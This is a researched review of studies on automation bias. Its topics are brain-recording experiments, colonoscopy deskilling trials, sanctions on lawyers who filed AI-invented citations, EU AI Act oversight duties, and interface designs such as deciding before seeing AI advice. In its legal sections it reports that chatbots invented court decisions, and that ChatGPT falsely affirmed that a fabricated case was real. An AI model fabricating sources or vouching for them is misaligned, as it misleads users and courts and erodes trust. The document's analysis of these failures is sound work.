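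Brain signals do not always follow trust, either. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 people used three music recommenders that correctly predicted whether they would like a song 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Participants trusted the 80% system most and the 20% system least, and these differences appeared within the first ten songs. But a slow brain rhythm called theta was strongest with the 50% system and weakest with the 80% system. One possible reason is that theta may have had more to do with uncertainty than with trust. A system that is wrong 80% of the time is still informative, because a listener can expect the opposite of what it predicts.

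Brain recordings might also show whether people who follow a machine's wrong advice have taken in the evidence against it. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) recorded people doing a drone surveillance task in virtual reality, sometimes with wrong cues from an AI. They later combined the recordings to simulate teams of eight. On difficult decisions with wrong cues, a majority vote of the human answers was right 42.6% of the time. A computer was right 68.3% of the time using only brain signals recorded before people answered.

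Baker's team conclude that visual information about the right answer was still present in the brain when operators followed the wrong cue. If so, the operators could still see the evidence but failed to use it. The computer may instead have picked up signs of hesitation, which would mean only that operators were less sure when they were about to make a mistake.

All these experiments recorded people's responses to a machine during the task. None tested people's unaided ability before and after long use, so none can show an adaptation that outlasts the task. Only Baker's team studied people who could act on the machine's wrong advice.

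### Essays written with ChatGPT

An essay-writing study from the MIT Media Lab lasted longer, with four sessions over four months. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded EEG from 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no tools, with 18 people in each group. Each person worked the same way for the first three sessions. In the fourth, chatbot users wrote without help and people who had written without help used the chatbot. Only 18 people completed that session, so about nine made each switch if they split evenly.

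The chatbot users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were the worst at quoting from them. In the fourth session, those who switched to writing without help did not fully catch up on these measures. The researchers call the accumulated drawbacks of using the chatbot "cognitive debt".

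Lower connectivity during chatbot use is not evidence of damage, because asking a chatbot for text is a different task from composing it. A bus passenger likewise uses their leg muscles less than someone walking the same route. The quoting result also has a simple explanation, since people find it hard to remember sentences they did not write.

Only the fourth session could show an effect that lasts after people stop using the chatbot. But the chatbot users had not written an essay without help in the earlier sessions, so there was no earlier unaided score to compare with. The people who started without tools had practised unaided writing three times. If the former chatbot users did worse than this group had, the reason could be missed practice rather than a lost ability.

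*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) adds that people in the fourth session wrote on topics they had seen before. Familiarity could have changed both their brain activity and their essays. The study had no group that wrote on a familiar topic with the same tool as before, so it could not measure how much familiarity mattered.

The sample was also small for the number of comparisons. Stanković's team calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The more usual 80% chance would require about 100 people, still almost twice as many as took part.

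The EEG analysis is also hard to evaluate because Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on connections between electrodes. If there were no real differences, about 50 of 1,000 tests would still look significant at the usual 5% threshold. They did correct for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell how consistently. Stanković and colleagues also note that in one frequency band, the chatbot group had more significant connections than the group without tools, which does not fit the claim that using no tools produced stronger connectivity throughout.

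According to the results section, people who switched from the chatbot to writing alone in the fourth session quoted their essays more accurately than people who switched the other way, but the discussion section reports the opposite. If the results section is right, memory for the essay depended more on the tool people used that day than on the one they had used for months, which would be evidence against a lasting effect.

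Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported similar warnings from scientists against drawing strong conclusions from such a small experiment. The study also provides little evidence about automation bias, because it did not test whether people accepted wrong statements from the chatbot.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Measuring how well people do their real work without AI would give better evidence on lost ability. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen to help doctors find adenomas.

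*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Once the system was introduced, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

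| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Average adenomas per patient with any | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Average advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance on AI was partly to blame.

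However, patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But patients' reasons for having the examination had also changed, and were unknown for more than a third of them. Sánchez adds that seasonal differences or trends over time could explain the drop. The study did not include similar centres without AI, which would have helped to rule these out.

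The number of adenomas is also weak evidence that fewer of the later patients had adenomas to find. If the doctors had become worse at spotting each adenoma, they should have found fewer in patients who had several, yet the average number among patients with at least one hardly changed. The evidence is weak because the data are also compatible with a fall of about a third of an adenoma per patient. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not fall either.

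If the drop was real, the doctors may have searched less actively when the AI was off, rather than lost skill. They were still using it on other days and may have got used to waiting for it to mark the screen, as the habit account predicts. Sánchez notes that the study does not show whether the cause was cognitive, behavioural or organisational, or whether the decline lasted.

### What happened after doctors stopped using AI

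A later Norwegian trial tested whether any decline remained after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure Norway uses instead of the adenoma detection rate.

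| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group had clearly changed by the end. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, but not between their patients, the inexperienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 3% higher than at the start. The experienced doctors' odds were 7% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. Three of the experienced doctors improved and three got worse, as might happen by chance.

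This does not refute the Polish result. The two studies used different measures, and even ignoring that, chance alone would produce a gap this large between their estimates for experienced doctors about one time in 14. The AI also did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning. Their first-phase and last-phase examinations were about 17 months apart on average, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

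Both results could be correct if the effect is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI between their unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance across the screen when they used AI, which could explain a decline if doctors kept searching that way on days without it.

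Pedersen's team also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after doctors began using AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, calls the result reassuring. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, a problem the Norwegian study also had because its doctors were inexperienced.

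Even a temporary decline could distort the results of AI trials. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of examinations before a trial. During the trial, the same doctors find them in 30% of examinations with AI and 22% without it. The trial would show a benefit of eight percentage points, but detection with AI would be only two points higher than before the trial, while detection without it would be six points lower. Randomly choosing which examinations use AI would not reveal the decline, because the same doctors perform both kinds. A trial would need a separate group of doctors who never use AI.

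### Why a brain signal does not identify the cause

Beyond the trivial sense in which all behaviour happens in the brain, the best-supported form of neurological adaptation is retrained attention. Most of the evidence for it is behavioural, such as experiments in which people monitored steady automation less well after about 20 minutes, and little comes from brain recordings. The only evidence for a stable trait is one small gene study with an implausibly large effect. No study reviewed here shows that using AI causes a lasting loss of ability, although few lasted long enough to detect one.

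A reliable brain signal would not rule out the attitude and habit accounts. Trust, habits and fast thinking all depend on brain activity, so each account predicts some difference in brain activity between people who accept a machine's errors and people who catch them. If a scan found less activity in areas involved in attention among nurses who had stopped checking doses, they might have stopped because they trusted the software or because checking had never helped. The scan could look the same either way.

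To distinguish these causes, researchers have to change one and see whether behaviour changes, as Shaw and Nave did when they offered pay and feedback. A similar test could separate lost skill from reduced effort in colonoscopy. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have them all work without it and tell half of each group that a second doctor would repeat some of their examinations. If the former AI users found fewer adenomas than the other doctors only when they didn't expect a second examination, they would still have the skill but be making less effort. If they found fewer even when they expected one, and still did so after months of practice without AI, that would be evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

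## Legal duties to check: invented citations and the EU AI Act

If people who stop checking a machine still know how to check, a duty to do so, backed by a penalty, might be enough to make them. Lawyers in US federal courts already face both. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for the law it cites, and judges can punish lawyers who cite cases they have not read. Checking whether a case exists usually takes only a minute or two in a legal database.

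### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply, and it produced several nonexistent court decisions that seemed to support Mata's side. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply and filed it in March 2023 without reading the cases.

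Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of these decisions. The judge, Kevin Castel, could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to supply copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT, which generated text for the decisions, and LoDuca filed that too. The lawyers admitted what had happened only in late May. On 22 June, Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. He wrote that the case would have looked quite different if they had told the truth when Avianca first raised the problem.

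LoDuca relied on his colleague, but Schwartz's mistake was close to strong automation bias. Schwartz told the court that he had searched for one of the cases, failed to find it, and assumed that ChatGPT had access to something he did not. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real and got the answer yes. He said he had not known that the program could invent cases, which fits the attitude account.

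In a post called *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had been naive to suspect in 2023 that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake.

### Lawyers who already knew the risk

Penalties have since grown. A federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake citations and factual misrepresentations, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*. In December 2025, an Illinois court fined a firm $50,000 and one of its lawyers $10,000.

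The Illinois lawyer had previously published on the dangers of using AI without verification, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. She said she knew that AI could hallucinate but not that it could make up cases. She also expected other partners to review her work, while the lead lawyer did not think his final review included checking the cases. Nobody caught the error, although each lawyer, like the paired students in the flying task, had a colleague who might have caught it.

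In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, the defendant's lawyer kept filing false citations even after a direct warning from the judge. In June 2025, he filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. When the judge demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and so did his next brief. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October, she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

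A Louisiana lawyer made a similar mistake. After a clerk found fabricated quotes in his draft, he asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge found seven quotes that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Both lawyers had reason to doubt the AI's work but used more AI instead of checking it themselves.

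A simple calculation suggests why bigger fines may not get such people to check. Suppose looking up a citation costs $5 of a lawyer's time, 1% of a chatbot's citations are invented, and courts notice half of the invented ones and fine the lawyer $5,000 for each. A lookup then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $25 in fines, so it is worth making. But a lawyer who thinks only one citation in 10,000 is invented will put the saving at 25 cents. Raising the fine to $60,000 increases that to $3, still less than the $5 lookup. Fines work best on people who already have a realistic idea of the risk and stop to consider it.

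However, these cases can't show how often penalties fail, because lawyers who started checking after reading about someone else's fine do not appear in the news.

Judges have also relied on AI without checking. Straight Arrow News reports that two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued error-riddled rulings in 2025 after failing to verify AI output. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI in *H. C. v. Contreras*, although Charlotin inferred the use of AI. A California appeals court reversed the judgment in that case in May 2026. Fines for lawyers don't make judges check, even though judges are supposed to catch invented cases.

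### Why the number of cases does not measure checking

Charlotin's database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported a total of about 712 at the end of 2025. But the number of new cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

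Some of that fall may disappear, because Charlotin will probably find more cases from recent months. He has apparently kept finding older cases. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, over 200 more than the database contained at the end of 2025.

Neither the rising total nor the falling number of new cases shows whether penalties work. The number of cases in the database depends on four things:

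cases counted = AI-assisted filings × share in which the AI invents something × share of those the filer fails to catch × share of those a court discusses

Penalties are mainly meant to reduce the third. With a few exceptions, Charlotin records decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and does not track all AI use in filings. Without the number of AI-assisted filings, nobody can work out the error rate. The figures in this table are invented to show the problem.

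| | AI-assisted filings | AI invents something | Filer misses it | Court discusses it | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 500 |
| Year 2 | 400,000 | 10% | 5% | 50% | 1,000 |
| Year 3 | 400,000 | 2% | 10% | 50% | 400 |

In year 2, the share of errors that people miss halves, but the count doubles because four times as many filings use AI. In year 3, the count falls even though people check less well, because the AI has improved. Charlotin told Robert that better AI was largely responsible for the real decline in 2026. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

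Many of the people in the database are not lawyers. A company analysis described in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) found that 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. In Canada the share was 83%, and 77% of the proceedings examined ended with a warning or no recorded sanction, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). People without legal training do not risk losing a licence, as lawyers do. They also may not know how to look up a case, so some of their errors are overreliance but not automation bias.

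Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), the company's own count from the database, counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. These figures exclude self-represented litigants, but the rise could still come from more lawyers using AI or more judges looking for its mistakes.

A better test is possible because courts have adopted rules on AI at different times. *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026) counts 797 court orders on AI use in filings. Researchers could randomly sample filings from before and after such an order, look up every citation, and compare the change in the rate of invented citations with the change in courts that had no order. Lawyers everywhere would have been using much the same AI, so a larger fall in the courts with orders would suggest that the orders had made people use AI less or check its output.

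### Who must do what under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act tries to prevent mistakes caused by automation bias. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit, education, policing and medicine. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

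The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads scans. Under Article 14, the software company must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must supply it in a way that helps them "to remain aware" that they may tend to over-rely on it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This oversight is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of people such as the patients. A provider that breaches its duty can face a substantial fine.

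Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this division does not match the causes of the bias. The company controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads and how much time they have. Only the company has an explicit duty concerning automation bias. They argue that the hospital should have one too, for the causes it controls, but that is their interpretation of the Act.

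Laux and Ruschemeier also consider awareness a limited remedy. A company might just add a notice that people tend to trust AI too much, but someone can know this and still not check, as the Illinois lawyer did. A lighter workload might reduce errors without making anyone more aware. They therefore read the requirement that oversight be effective as a duty to take measures that actually reduce the bias. They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

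Enforcement would be difficult under either reading. One wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, because the overseer might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts would have to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records, such as those showing how many seconds each decision took.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers it unfair if women's selection rate is below 80% of men's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75% and it fails the test, but it would have passed if it had picked one more woman. An overseer who accepts the list may be showing automation bias, or may reasonably think the numbers are too small to matter.

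The Act mentions only overreliance, so providers might protect themselves by encouraging overseers to doubt everything, and overseers would then reject more good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some extra human error to keep humans in charge of decisions.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, so there is no experience yet of how they work in practice. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, the starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

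### Three experiments on warnings

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested roughly the kind of notice a provider might use. Participants pretended to be doctors diagnosing a fictitious disease, and had to say whether dark or light cells were more common in tissue samples. They classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI, then 25 without it. The AI was right about 50 samples and wrong about ten, all with one particular 60–40 mixture of colours. Anyone who looked carefully could see the mistake.

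In the first experiment, 175 Spanish-speaking students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, or that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people recruited online all read that AI can help reduce human error, and half also read that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and make wrong recommendations. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but worked without AI throughout. The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

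| Experiment | Message | With AI | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy. The "20% wrong" group did better on average than the "80% correct" group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearest result came in the second half of the AI-assisted task, when the "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the group given no information. By then the uninformed students had started to follow the AI more, while the warned students had stayed cautious.

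The general warning significantly reduced errors in the second experiment, but the same wording had no significant effect in the third while the AI was on. Across both experiments, participants misclassified about 24% of the misleading samples with the warning and about 32% without it. The warning probably helps a little, but warned participants still made far more errors than those who worked without AI, whose error rate was 4%.

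Vicente and Matute are more confident that the warning stopped people from repeating the AI's mistake when they later worked unaided. In the third experiment, unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than the group that had never had AI, while warned participants did not. But the warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment only weakly supports this benefit. The warnings also made no clear difference to how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which participants with AI tended to label as the AI would have. The results did not clearly depend on whether the AI's mistakes were missed diseases or false alarms.

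Knowing the error rate was not enough to protect people. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about accuracy followed the wrong advice most often, yet they later estimated that 22% of the advice was wrong, closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate. They gave their estimates at the end, so they may have realised too late how often the advice was wrong. Still, the result is hard to explain if people accept errors only because they overestimate the machine's accuracy.

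The warnings did not make people reject more good advice, but this task was unlikely to reveal that effect, because participants could see the right answer themselves and made almost no mistakes on most other samples. A radiologist who becomes suspicious of good advice on a difficult scan cannot simply see the right answer. The online experiments also took less than 15 minutes, whereas overseers under Article 14 are supposed to "remain" aware, possibly for years.

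### Blame for not looking and for looking

Penalties for accepting a machine's error are usually based on the assumption that the person was at fault. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this is often true, but that the fault differs between weak and strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, the fault is negligence. The person had a duty to check, could have done so, and exposed others to avoidable harm by not checking, even if unintentionally. In strong automation bias, the fault is misplaced deference. The person treats the machine's judgment as more credible than their own just because it comes from the machine.

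Jovchevski and colleagues describe a radiologist who sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient who has smoked heavily. Both are reasons for more tests, but the software labels the nodule benign and the radiologist discharges the patient. Asked why, the radiologist can say only that the software is usually right. They consider this answer inadequate because it gives a reason to trust the software but none that concerns this patient. A person makes the decision so that someone weighs the evidence in the case at hand.

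One could reply that the software's being usually right is sometimes the best available reason to follow it. If it is right in nine out of ten of its disagreements with radiologists, patients are better off when the radiologist defers to it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a machine reliably outperforms people on tasks they cannot verify, and that a person may follow the machine after weighing the evidence. They object to following it on reputation alone. The disagreement is partly about whether a professional owes the patient the most accurate decision or one based on reasons specific to that patient.

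Their two kinds of fault, negligence and deference, also do not cover every case. Some of the Berlin students opened every reading they needed but did not take in what it showed. It would be hard to call them negligent, since they did look, or deferential, since they did not knowingly override the evidence.

If the neurological claim were true, professionals who failed to check would escape much of the blame for negligence. People are normally to blame only for what they could have avoided, and neither instruction nor motivation could have made these professionals check. The case for fining them as a deterrent would be weaker for the same reason. Blame for deferring to the software would be harder to assess, because a radiologist whose brain automatically gave it too much weight would not have chosen to do so, but might still be able to notice the conflict and ask a colleague.

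Some responsibility would remain even then. A driver who falls asleep cannot steer, but is to blame for setting out exhausted. Similarly, a lawyer who knew that people stop checking chatbots' answers could have asked someone else to look up every citation, or not used a chatbot. A hospital that knew its staff could not catch the software's errors would be at fault for relying on them to do so. Courts could also still make lawyers pay the costs they caused, since compensation does not depend on whether the lawyer could have done better.

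The evidence does not support so strong a claim, though. A one-sentence warning changed behaviour in Vicente and Matute's second experiment, as did pay combined with feedback in Shaw and Nave's research. People can check more than they do, so they can be to blame for not checking, but how much blame they deserve depends on how hard it was to do better. Participants who worked alone misclassified 4% of the misleading samples, while those who had AI advice misclassified 32% despite a warning. When a tool makes such an easily avoided mistake that common, it is harder to call each person careless, and whoever gave them the tool shares the blame.

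## Interfaces designed to make people check

Designers can also try to make people check through the interface itself, without warnings or fines. One way is cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes a person think before accepting advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" can interrupt a doctor who has settled on an answer too soon. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Building on the fast-thinking account, they argued that people rarely work through each recommendation and instead go by a general impression of how good the AI is.

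### Deciding first, waiting or asking

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

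Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs. In one, people decided before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. In another, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image and waited 30 seconds for its advice. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button. For comparison, people also did the task with the advice shown immediately, and with no AI.

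| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With the forcing interfaces, people accepted wrong advice a quarter less often, but they still did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than they did with no AI. Their accuracy across all the meals hardly changed, because they also benefited less from good advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, their accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67%.

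The three designs did not differ significantly, but the experiment was too small to rank them, with fewer than 50 people per design on average. Making people ask for advice may be the weakest design, because Shaw and Nave's participants also had to ask their chatbot for help, and once they did, they accepted most of its wrong answers.

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design worked and how much people liked it. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95, compared with 2.64 when the advice appeared immediately). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but both differences could be due to chance. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less, and some of them may have liked it less because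 they had noticed its mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants in half by need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking. In the higher half, acceptance of wrong advice fell from 77% to 57% with forcing. In the lower half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already enjoy thinking, and so could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is thin, since the share who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice rose by similar amounts in the two groups, 21 and 17 points.

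Oddly, people who enjoy thinking accepted more of the wrong advice. The others made more mistakes of their own, and choosing a different wrong ingredient from the AI's did not count as accepting its advice. They do not seem to have been more sceptical. A low rate of accepting wrong advice can therefore be a sign of poor work.

### Trainee teachers who decided first

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the effect of deciding before seeing AI advice with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for the choice. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student was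 not engaged.

One group saw the AI's recommendation before answering, another answered first and could revise after seeing it, and a third had no AI. Half the recommendations were wrong. The table shows how often the final plan and reason both matched the answer an expert panel had approved.

| | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI first | 37.3% | 66.2% |
| Decided first | 53.5% | 65.2% |

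Yan's comparisons with the third group imply that trainees without AI got about 51% right. Seeing the AI first lowered trainees' accuracy by about 14 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by about 15 when it was right. Trainees who decided before seeing the AI avoided the loss and kept nearly all of the gain. If deciding first had only made them stick to their initial answers, they would have lost the gain too.

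The small loss when the advice was right is uncertain. Adjusted for trainees' earlier performance, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 3.

Before the trainees who saw the AI's advice first gave their final answer, a message asked them to reread the scenario and told them they could change their minds. They still copied both parts of the wrong recommendation 47% of the time, compared with 26% for those who had decided first. Without a group that got no such message, we can't tell whether it helped, but it was clearly less effective than deciding first.

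Results from other settings are less encouraging. Deciding first made little difference to the breast radiologists in Milan described earlier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, most clearly among people with a low need for cognition.

The difference may arise because a radiologist has to look at the image whether the advice comes before or after, so deciding first may add little thought. A trainee with a recommendation already on the screen can skip interpreting the classroom. If so, forcing people to decide first should help most with tasks where the advice lets them avoid looking at the evidence.

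### Doctors who compared notes with GPT-4

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 US doctors. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and comment on each diagnosis. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 wrote their answers first, using conventional resources, and then pasted them into the system with the case.

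| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Doctors who went first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This is compatible with Yan's result. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI scored about 87% on its own, so anything that made doctors follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. The trial shows how order affects the use of good advice, but it can't show how often doctors would have accepted bad advice. There was still some sign of harm among doctors who assessed the case before seeing the AI's advice, whose scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and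 fell in 12.

The 75% baseline also came from the initial answers of the doctors who went first, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. Comparing them with a group that revised its answers without AI would have shown how much.

Deciding first had an unexpected drawback: the doctors' answers influenced the AI, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when it had received them, but in only 3% when it had not. A doctor who wanted a second opinion may have got back a version of their own, and felt more confident for no good reason. Designers could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

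Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the tailored system, since ordinary ChatGPT had barely helped the American doctors in Goh and Gallo's trial on the same cases. But this compares separate trials, and 32% of the doctors in the earlier one had never used generative AI, compared with about 8% in the new one. The new system also required every doctor to paste in the whole case, so its advice did not depend on how well they asked questions.

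### When an explanation helps

An explanation could make checking easier by revealing a flaw in the AI's reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the law questions. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, with highlighted words for the reviews and a short argument for the law questions.

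The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants came to rely on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

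Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that many explanations fail because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this by asking participants to find which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time.

If the AI only names an exit from a maze 50 squares wide and 50 high, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, which is slow. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it goes through a wall. In the experiment, the route drawn for every wrong suggestion went through a wall. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions in these large mazes when the AI drew its route.

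The same kind of drawing made no detectable difference in a maze of 10 by 10 squares, and no clear difference in one of 25 by 25. People can solve the smaller maze about as quickly as they can check the route, so the drawing saves them no work there. When the AI instead listed its moves in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. The list contained the same information as the drawing, but people had to trace each move onto the maze themselves.

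Fifteen people saw an even clearer drawing, which turned blue where the route crossed a wall. Together they accepted none of about 45 wrong suggestions. The group was small, but the result suggests that people reject advice readily enough when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

In the meal task, the AI's explanation saved people little work. The AI estimated how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut, but its mistake was leaving an ingredient off the list. To catch the mistake, a person had to compare the list with the photograph and work out which food had the most carbohydrate, which was the original task.

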